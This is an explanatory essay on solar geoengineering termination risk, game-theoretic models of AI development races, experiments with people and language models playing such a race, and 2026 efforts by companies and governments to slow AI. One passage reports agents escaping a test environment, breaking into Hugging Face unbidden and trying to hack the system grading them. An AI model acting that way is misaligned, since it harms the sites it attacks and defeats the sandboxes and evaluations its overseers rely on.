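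No treaty covers solar geoengineering as a whole. After an American start-up released small balloons of sulphur dioxide from Mexico in 2022, the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments. In 2024, governments at the UN Environment Assembly could not even agree to set up an expert group on the subject.

The most serious danger is stopping. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, but carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If a programme that was offsetting a degree of warming ended, most of that degree would return within a decade or two, much faster than crops and ecosystems could adjust. In 2013, Seth Baum and colleagues described how a war or pandemic could stop the flights and add rapid warming to a disaster already under way. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied in 2018 that this would be fairly easy to avoid, because countries would have months to resume the flights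 and could keep spare aircraft in several places. Their argument holds as long as at least one capable country survives the first disaster and still wants the cooling.

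## Models of a race in which haste costs safety

A team racing to develop a technology first can improve its chance of winning by skipping safety tests, but everyone suffers if the technology goes wrong. Similarly, a country that burns coal gets all the energy but bears only part of the warming. Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models of technology races, mostly with advanced AI in mind. The models can't predict how likely a disaster is, because nobody can measure the quantities in them. They are useful for working out which conditions make a race more or less dangerous, though their results partly conflict.

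### Capability minus safety

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

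A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, because capabilities differ widely while dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

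Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. It also loses ε/*n* from the added risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. At the Nash equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

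Now suppose each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others'. It wins if the other *n* − 1 teams are all less capable, which has probability (*x*/µ)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Weaker teams choose less safety, so safety *s* rises with *x* at a rate *s*′. By lowering its safety by ε, a team can overtake rivals whose capability exceeds its own by up to ε/(1 − *s*′). Comparing gain and loss as before gives *se*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *s*′) = *x*, whose solution is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).

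In the third case, every team knows every team's capability, and the best team leads the second by ∆. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its safety to just under *s* − ∆, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − ∆, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) for losing. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* is at most ∆/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

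Averaging 1 − *s* over all possible winners gives the probability of disaster:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if µ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>/[(*n* + 1)µ<sup>*n*</sup>] |
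| Everyone's capability | ∆/*e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if µ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (µ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/[*e*(*n* + 1)µ<sup>*n*</sup>] |

With µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Their own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

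In this model, more teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win. When teams have no information about capabilities, a team that lowers its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by 0.05, however many rivals it has. The cut can cause a disaster only if that team wins, which happens in half of all cases with two teams but only a fifth with five, so a team in a larger race has less to lose by taking risks. Halving the enmity between teams makes the race much safer, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

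### Why knowledge adds danger

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose one safety level for every situation, so if it takes risks, it takes them even when it is far ahead and doesn't need to. Once it knows more, it can take risks where they are most likely to benefit it. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team that knows only that its own capability is 0.5 out of a possible 2 will choose a safety level of 0.25. It will probably lose, so it rarely bears the consequences of that choice. If both capabilities are public and the gap is only 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2. Stronger teams are more careful, but safety has a maximum, so their extra care does not make up for the risks taken by weak teams or in close races.

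Public information can be safer than private information. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 0.50 if teams know nothing about capabilities, 0.78 if each knows only its own and 0.67 if each knows every team's. More teams can also make the race safer when each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. So the only general rule about information in this model is that complete ignorance is safest.

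### Assumptions that produce the result

The race leaves every team worse off. With two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 and public information, each team has an even chance of winning, and the winner's AI is safe 58 per cent of the time. Each team's expected payoff is therefore about 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both took complete precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the same kind of calculation to study firms' promises to share extraordinary profits.

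The teams in the model can't agree to be careful because each chooses once, without seeing what the others choose. A team can't respond when a rival cuts its safety tests, or slow down in exchange for the rival doing the same. The model therefore leaves out the cooperation that can arise when a prisoner's dilemma is repeated.

In the model, there is also exactly one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If a careful team wins, the danger is over, even if a careless rival is a month behind. This makes winning more valuable than it might be in reality, where losers could keep developing their own systems. It also makes the race a pure step risk, meaning that all the danger comes at the finish.

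Finally, the model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score. A team without rivals would do so, reducing the risk to zero. This result resembles Bostrom's argument that a single ruler would remove the dangers of competition, but it follows from the model's assumption that disasters happen only because people hurry. If nobody knows how to build the technology safely, a single team could still cause a disaster.

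### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

It seems natural that a worse disaster would make competitors more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, argues that in some races it would not. Two players are close to being able to deploy an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the other player gets a share *S*. Otherwise both players suffer a loss *D*. The payoffs are therefore:

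- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is.

Suppose *I* = 1, π = 0.8, *D* = 20, and the second player gets nothing. Going first is better than coming second for any prize above 1.25, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. With a prize of 5, the first player can expect to lose 1 and the second 4, so each hurries to deploy first despite the expected loss. If the disaster were ten times worse (*D* = 200), the upper limit would rise to 51.25 and the lower one would stay at 1.25.

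Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, going first is worth an extra 0.1 × 20 = 2. That is more than what it gives up by deploying, so it would go first even if the prize were worthless. The size of the disaster matters again here, but a larger one makes this player hurry more.

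The argument compares going first only with coming second. If neither player deployed, both would get 0, which is better than losing 1. With a prize of 5, the game is therefore closer to a stag hunt in which each side expects the other to deploy. Tan defends the comparison by arguing that the race is already under way and the rival will not stop. This may be true of some races, but it is an assumption of the model.

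In Tan's comparison, waiting also gives no extra time for safety research. If holding back delayed deployment long enough to raise π from 0.8 to 0.9 for the player who came second, the lower limit would rise from 1.25 to 3.75, and a larger *D* would raise it further. In 2022, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe had modelled a race in which waiting does let competitors learn more about a risky technology.

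Tan's remedies include making developers liable for harm and sharing the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the second player receives at least 44 per cent of the prize, because coming second is then not bad enough to justify a reckless deployment. That is a large share to promise a rival, and the promise would be hard to enforce against a winner who had just gained overwhelming power. Liability has a similar weakness, since no court could collect damages after an extinction, though Tan expects the threat of liability to deter some reckless deployments.

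### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the severity of a disaster does affect what states choose. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe, which lowers its chance of winning. A state can therefore reduce the total danger by pausing instead of racing, which it could not do in Tan's model.

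The cost of catastrophe is *C*, measured against a safe win worth 1. The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing. A further quantity, σ, stands for uncertainty about the technology. As σ rises, a lead in capability, or the speed gained by racing, does less to determine the winner. For two equally capable states, the published formulas give these results:

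| | Only racing is stable | Racing and pausing are both stable | Each state pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

The middle column is a stag hunt, so assurance that the other side will pause could be enough to end the race. It may not be enough when the states are unequal. With *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 2, a state that would win 88 per cent of the time on equal terms pauses, because it has little to gain from taking risks. The weaker state races anyway, since cutting corners is its best chance of winning. An agreement would then have to offer the weaker state something more than assurance.

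In Roussel and colleagues' model, a disaster can be worse than a safe win is good. This departs less from the 2013 model than they suggest, because only the relative values of the three outcomes matter. If winning brings an advantage *W* and a disaster does harm *C*, the equivalent enmity *e* in the 2013 model is *W*/(1 + *C*). When *W* is 1 and *C* is 9, *e* is only 0.1, and the risk for five fully informed teams with µ = 2 falls from 67 per cent to about 12. The 2013 model therefore also predicts more caution from competitors who fear disaster more than defeat.

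The case for a pause depends on the assumption that pausing removes all the risk. If a pause left superintelligence nearly as dangerous as before, states would slow down and gain little safety. The 15 per cent figure is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. They also argue from opinion polls and international declarations that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They may be right, but signing a declaration is easy and doesn't show that a government's estimate is high enough for it to prefer a pause. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

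### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that decide at every moment, rather than once, how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

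The simplest version has a constant risk of disaster, λ per unit of time, once the leading firm has passed the limit of safety. If both firms start at that limit and race forever, their profits grow at rate α − β until a disaster. With a discount rate *r*, racing is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) to each firm, in units of current profit. If both pace, limiting their speed to *g* so that safety can keep up, their profits grow at the lower rate *g*(α − β) without risk of disaster, and pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) to each. Pacing is better for both if λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β).

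A firm that slows down alone is in a worse position. It loses growth of (1 − *g*)α and gets nothing back from a slower rival. That makes a second, higher threshold:

| Risk | Outcome for firms starting at the limit of safety |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only; lasting mutual pacing is not an equilibrium |
| Between the two thresholds | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium; both racing forever is not |

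With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and *r* is 3, racing is worth about 0.34 and pacing 0.40. Both firms would rather pace, but neither gains by slowing down if it is sure the other will race regardless. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less by waiting for it. If *g* rises to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

A low risk per unit of time is therefore not reassuring in this model, because firms that race forever under any constant risk will eventually have a disaster. The firms also count only their own lost profits, so a public that cared about survival for other reasons would want them to pace at levels of risk where they still prefer to race.

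Even when the risk is high, a firm with a lead may go past the limit of safety for a while before it lets its rival catch up. If safety research is already far behind, the leader may race forever, because it would lose too much by waiting.

As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two firms can both hold back if each threatens to race forever once the other starts racing. This threat is believable when risk is in the middle range, because racing is then the best response to a rival that will never slow down again.

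### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing its conduct

A threat to retaliate only works if firms can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay during which a firm can hide its most capable models before deploying them. With a constant λ of 0.9 and the other numbers above, mutual pacing survives only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 units of time. In 0.6 units, a firm that secretly raced would more than triple its profits through its own progress, barring disaster. With a longer delay, it could build a lasting lead before its rival responded, so neither firm would trust the other to pace.

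Knowledge adds danger in the 2013 model but reduces it in the later one because the two models deal with different kinds of knowledge. Teams in the 2013 model learn how capable everyone is and then make one final choice, so the knowledge only helps them decide where to take risks. Firms in the later model learn what their rivals are doing and can still respond, which makes secret racing less profitable. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) points out that in a race with a single simultaneous choice, no one can observe a rival's action before choosing. In 2024 Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager studied how incomplete information about rivals' unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

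In the July model, a firm that stops developing can never start again. If rivals take too long to notice that a firm has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain, even when they would have stopped with perfect information. The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a middling level of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever.

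Faster detection can at first make matters worse, though. If a firm expects to find out fairly soon that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait and stop second, and if both wait, neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, the equilibrium in which both stop at once can therefore disappear as monitoring improves, and return only when detection becomes fast enough.

Ideally, then, rivals would know whether others are keeping an agreement but not exactly how far ahead or behind they are. The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, because an inspector who checks whether a laboratory is racing will also find out what it has built. Ignorance is also more harmful in practice than in the 2013 model, where teams that know nothing still have the right probabilities. The Americans who feared a German bomb, and later a missile gap, had little information and assumed the worst.

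### People playing the race

All these models assume that competitors calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a test of how people behave. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

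The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and if the players tied, each got 50. But a winner could lose everything, and the probability of that was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that attitudes to risk would affect how often they played it. But the two groups behaved almost identically, and scores on a test of attitudes to risk did not predict players' choices. Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results.

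Players who chose Unsafe when the risk was high were not necessarily reckless. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a single Unsafe choice against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent chance of losing it even in the most dangerous version.

The clearest pattern was that a player's odds of playing Unsafe roughly doubled when the opponent had played it in the previous round. This fits the idea that one competitor's carelessness spreads to others, but it does not prove causation, because the opponents' choices were not randomly assigned.

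The evidence for the claim in the study's title is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was clear only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han did not predict any of these patterns in advance, so the experiment would need to be repeated to confirm them.

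The game also leaves out shared disaster. A careless player in the theoretical models can harm everyone, but in the game a setback affects only the winner, and the loser keeps its points. The results therefore provide some evidence about rivalry, but little about whether people would hold back to avoid a common catastrophe.

### Language models playing the race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models, in a study that included both authors of the human experiment. Seven models each supplied 60 sequences of play. Over the first five rounds they chose Unsafe at very different rates:

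| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human rate, but it hardly reacted to its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of human choices. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns, though 13 per cent of the sequences fit none of them. Humans produced all eleven patterns, but all of Claude Opus 5's sequences fit just two.

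Adding competitors did not have a consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. The points that players could earn in each round also changed with group size, so this is not a fair test of the claim that more teams mean more danger.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested understanding thoroughly only in another, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. Presenting the same game with a different story changed that model's rate of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points.

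Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they represented was very cautious or very fond of risk. Changing the description from most to least cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas the human players' measured risk attitudes made almost no difference. If companies or governments let such systems make decisions in a real race, the systems' choices would depend heavily on how the job was described to them.

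## The race to build advanced AI and the attempts to slow it

Several American companies and a few Chinese ones are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. In 2026, leaders of the American companies began to say publicly that all of them should slow down, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about the risks. By early December the companies had accepted outside auditors and the governments had announced a channel for reporting incidents, but they had not agreed on any limit on how fast AI may improve.

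### Who is racing, and for what

Many of the people building these systems describe a race that nobody can leave on their own. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He expected AI to match his own work within a year, but reasoned that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still improve and end his career anyway.

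Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of AI firms in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". One of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public and spoke of a potential market of $30 trillion. Each new model is expensive to develop, so a company that loses its investors may not be able to afford the next one.

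Governments care more about power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI is China getting ahead, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026)). President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. Such remarks reflect the belief that the first country to build something like artificial general intelligence will use it to gain a lasting strategic advantage, a view that The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes to many American policymakers and think tanks.

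China's government has said less about winning. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting factories, public services and households to use AI, rather than building the most capable system first. But DeepSeek's founder has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence. The race among companies is therefore well documented in both countries, while the evidence for a race between governments comes mainly from the US government.

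### How far ahead the Americans are

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed and sell access. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

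Both estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap between the laboratories could be larger or smaller than estimated. The gap also depends on what one measures. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that the United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. By the estimates Bauschard cites, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources differ on what counts as one.

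### Safety work under competitive pressure

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic began offering Claude to the public the following March, explaining that the gap between its model and what was already public had narrowed. Holding Claude back delayed Anthropic's own product by about a year but did not stop the race.

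The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers, when it had once given them months. People who knew about the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety rules to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, and to make one only if the overall risk would not rise much.

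*Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, too, had weakened its commitments by dropping its pledge not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. A player in a prisoner's dilemma reasons the same way, as does a player in a stag hunt who expects the others to defect.

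But companies have also held products back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at breaking into software. About two months later it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company's record mixed and adds that outsiders can't always tell when circumstances have forced a company to do the right thing.

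### The summer of 2026

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for laws under which independent testers would examine the most powerful models and the government could block dangerous ones, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up.

The employees who signed the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing the development of the most advanced systems. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They were mainly worried about AI that does AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

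John Schulman, chief scientist at the company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge would help if the race is a stag hunt. However, signing requires little commitment, and most of the signatories do not decide what their companies build.

OpenAI then acted alone, saying in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Later that month it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and error.

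By then the company had disclosed that AI agents had escaped their closed test environment, connected to the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share code and models, though nobody had told them to attack it. Amodei later wrote that the agents had behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded their work.

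### Amodei's essay of 12 September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

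Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then were not good enough at deceiving people or acting on their own for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later models. Current models are, so extra time would now be useful. He thought that another year or two of safety research before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

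His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
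3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

On the same day, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also publicly supported being able to slow down, according to a comment a Google researcher added to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories, but pointed to other forces still pushing for acceleration.

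### What Amodei says about China

Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slowed more than that, Amodei argues, Chinese projects could pull ahead and would then run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if the Chinese projects escaped those risks, he argues, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

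He therefore wants to protect the lead. In the essay, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Simple arithmetic shows how closely the slowdown and the chip controls depend on each other. Suppose China is three months behind and both countries are progressing at the same speed. If the Americans slow to half speed, China catches up after six months. In that time the Americans make three months' worth of progress, so they have gained three months. At a quarter speed, China would catch up after four months, and the gain would again be three months. However gently or sharply the leader slows down, the time it gains before losing its lead equals the lead itself. It can gain more only if its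 rival also slows down. The table shows how much time the Americans would gain by going at half speed:

| China's speed | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 7 months |
| Reduced by a quarter | 6 months | 14 months |
| Reduced by half | No limit | No limit |

If Raschka's and Epoch AI's estimates of the American lead are right, American restraint alone could not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. This is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese companies learn from American models and might slow down when the Americans did. Still, it explains why a plan for slowing AI includes measures to hold China back.

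Those measures make the third step harder. China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, complained that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while accepting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. The complaint is self-interested but accurate. A government that expects to stay behind permanently has less reason to accept inspectors, and the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

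### "Free to slow down"

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down but to stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He thought the companies should be disciplined by product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, rather than by a system of government approval. Sacks also said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

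Sacks's answer applies to a pause by one company, but not to an agreement among several. He is right that no law forces a company to train its next model as fast as it can, and OpenAI had just stopped some of its training without asking anybody. But as in the race models, each company may keep going even when all of them would rather slow down together. Competitors who agree to limit their products may also break competition law, which is presumably one of the legal difficulties Amodei had in mind.

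Amodei wrote in November that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability was not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees. Liability law will at least be tested in Europe, where strict product liability rules that cover AI start to apply on 9 December 2026.

### Pauses, talks and an accord

OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains such models without a live internet connection, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

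OpenAI did not make its August and September pauses conditional on anything its rivals did. The pauses of reinforcement learning and of the most capable models each lasted about two weeks or less. They are good evidence that a company can stop to deal with a problem of its own, but not that it would stay stopped for a year while competitors carried on.

During the second pause, Trump hosted the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name did not limit it to machines that surpass people. The governments also agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents, which some people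 compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The White House did not make clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In early October, Bessent was still saying that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not reveal how fast the other side is building AI, which each would need to know before slowing down.

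On 29 September Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it encouraged steps across the industry similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

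The accord is coordinated, unlike OpenAI's pauses. All six companies face the same deadlines, so none has to worry that hiring auditors will put it behind the others. But the deadlines concern safety staff, auditors and controls, and do not limit how fast the companies can improve their models. The commitments also remain voluntary.

### Chips as a move in the race

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Testifying for Anthropic in the Senate in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) said that access to these chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. Less than a week later, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue for the US government.

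US export controls on advanced chips became stricter on 19 November 2026. A new rule requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using data centres in other countries for access to Nvidia chips they could not import. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that the Chinese company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely, though Moonshot has an interest in making the controls sound harmful. If all Chinese laboratories slowed down that much, American laboratories could halve their speed without losing their lead.

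Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met at the Shenzhen summit on the day the rule took effect. According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders the same day that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

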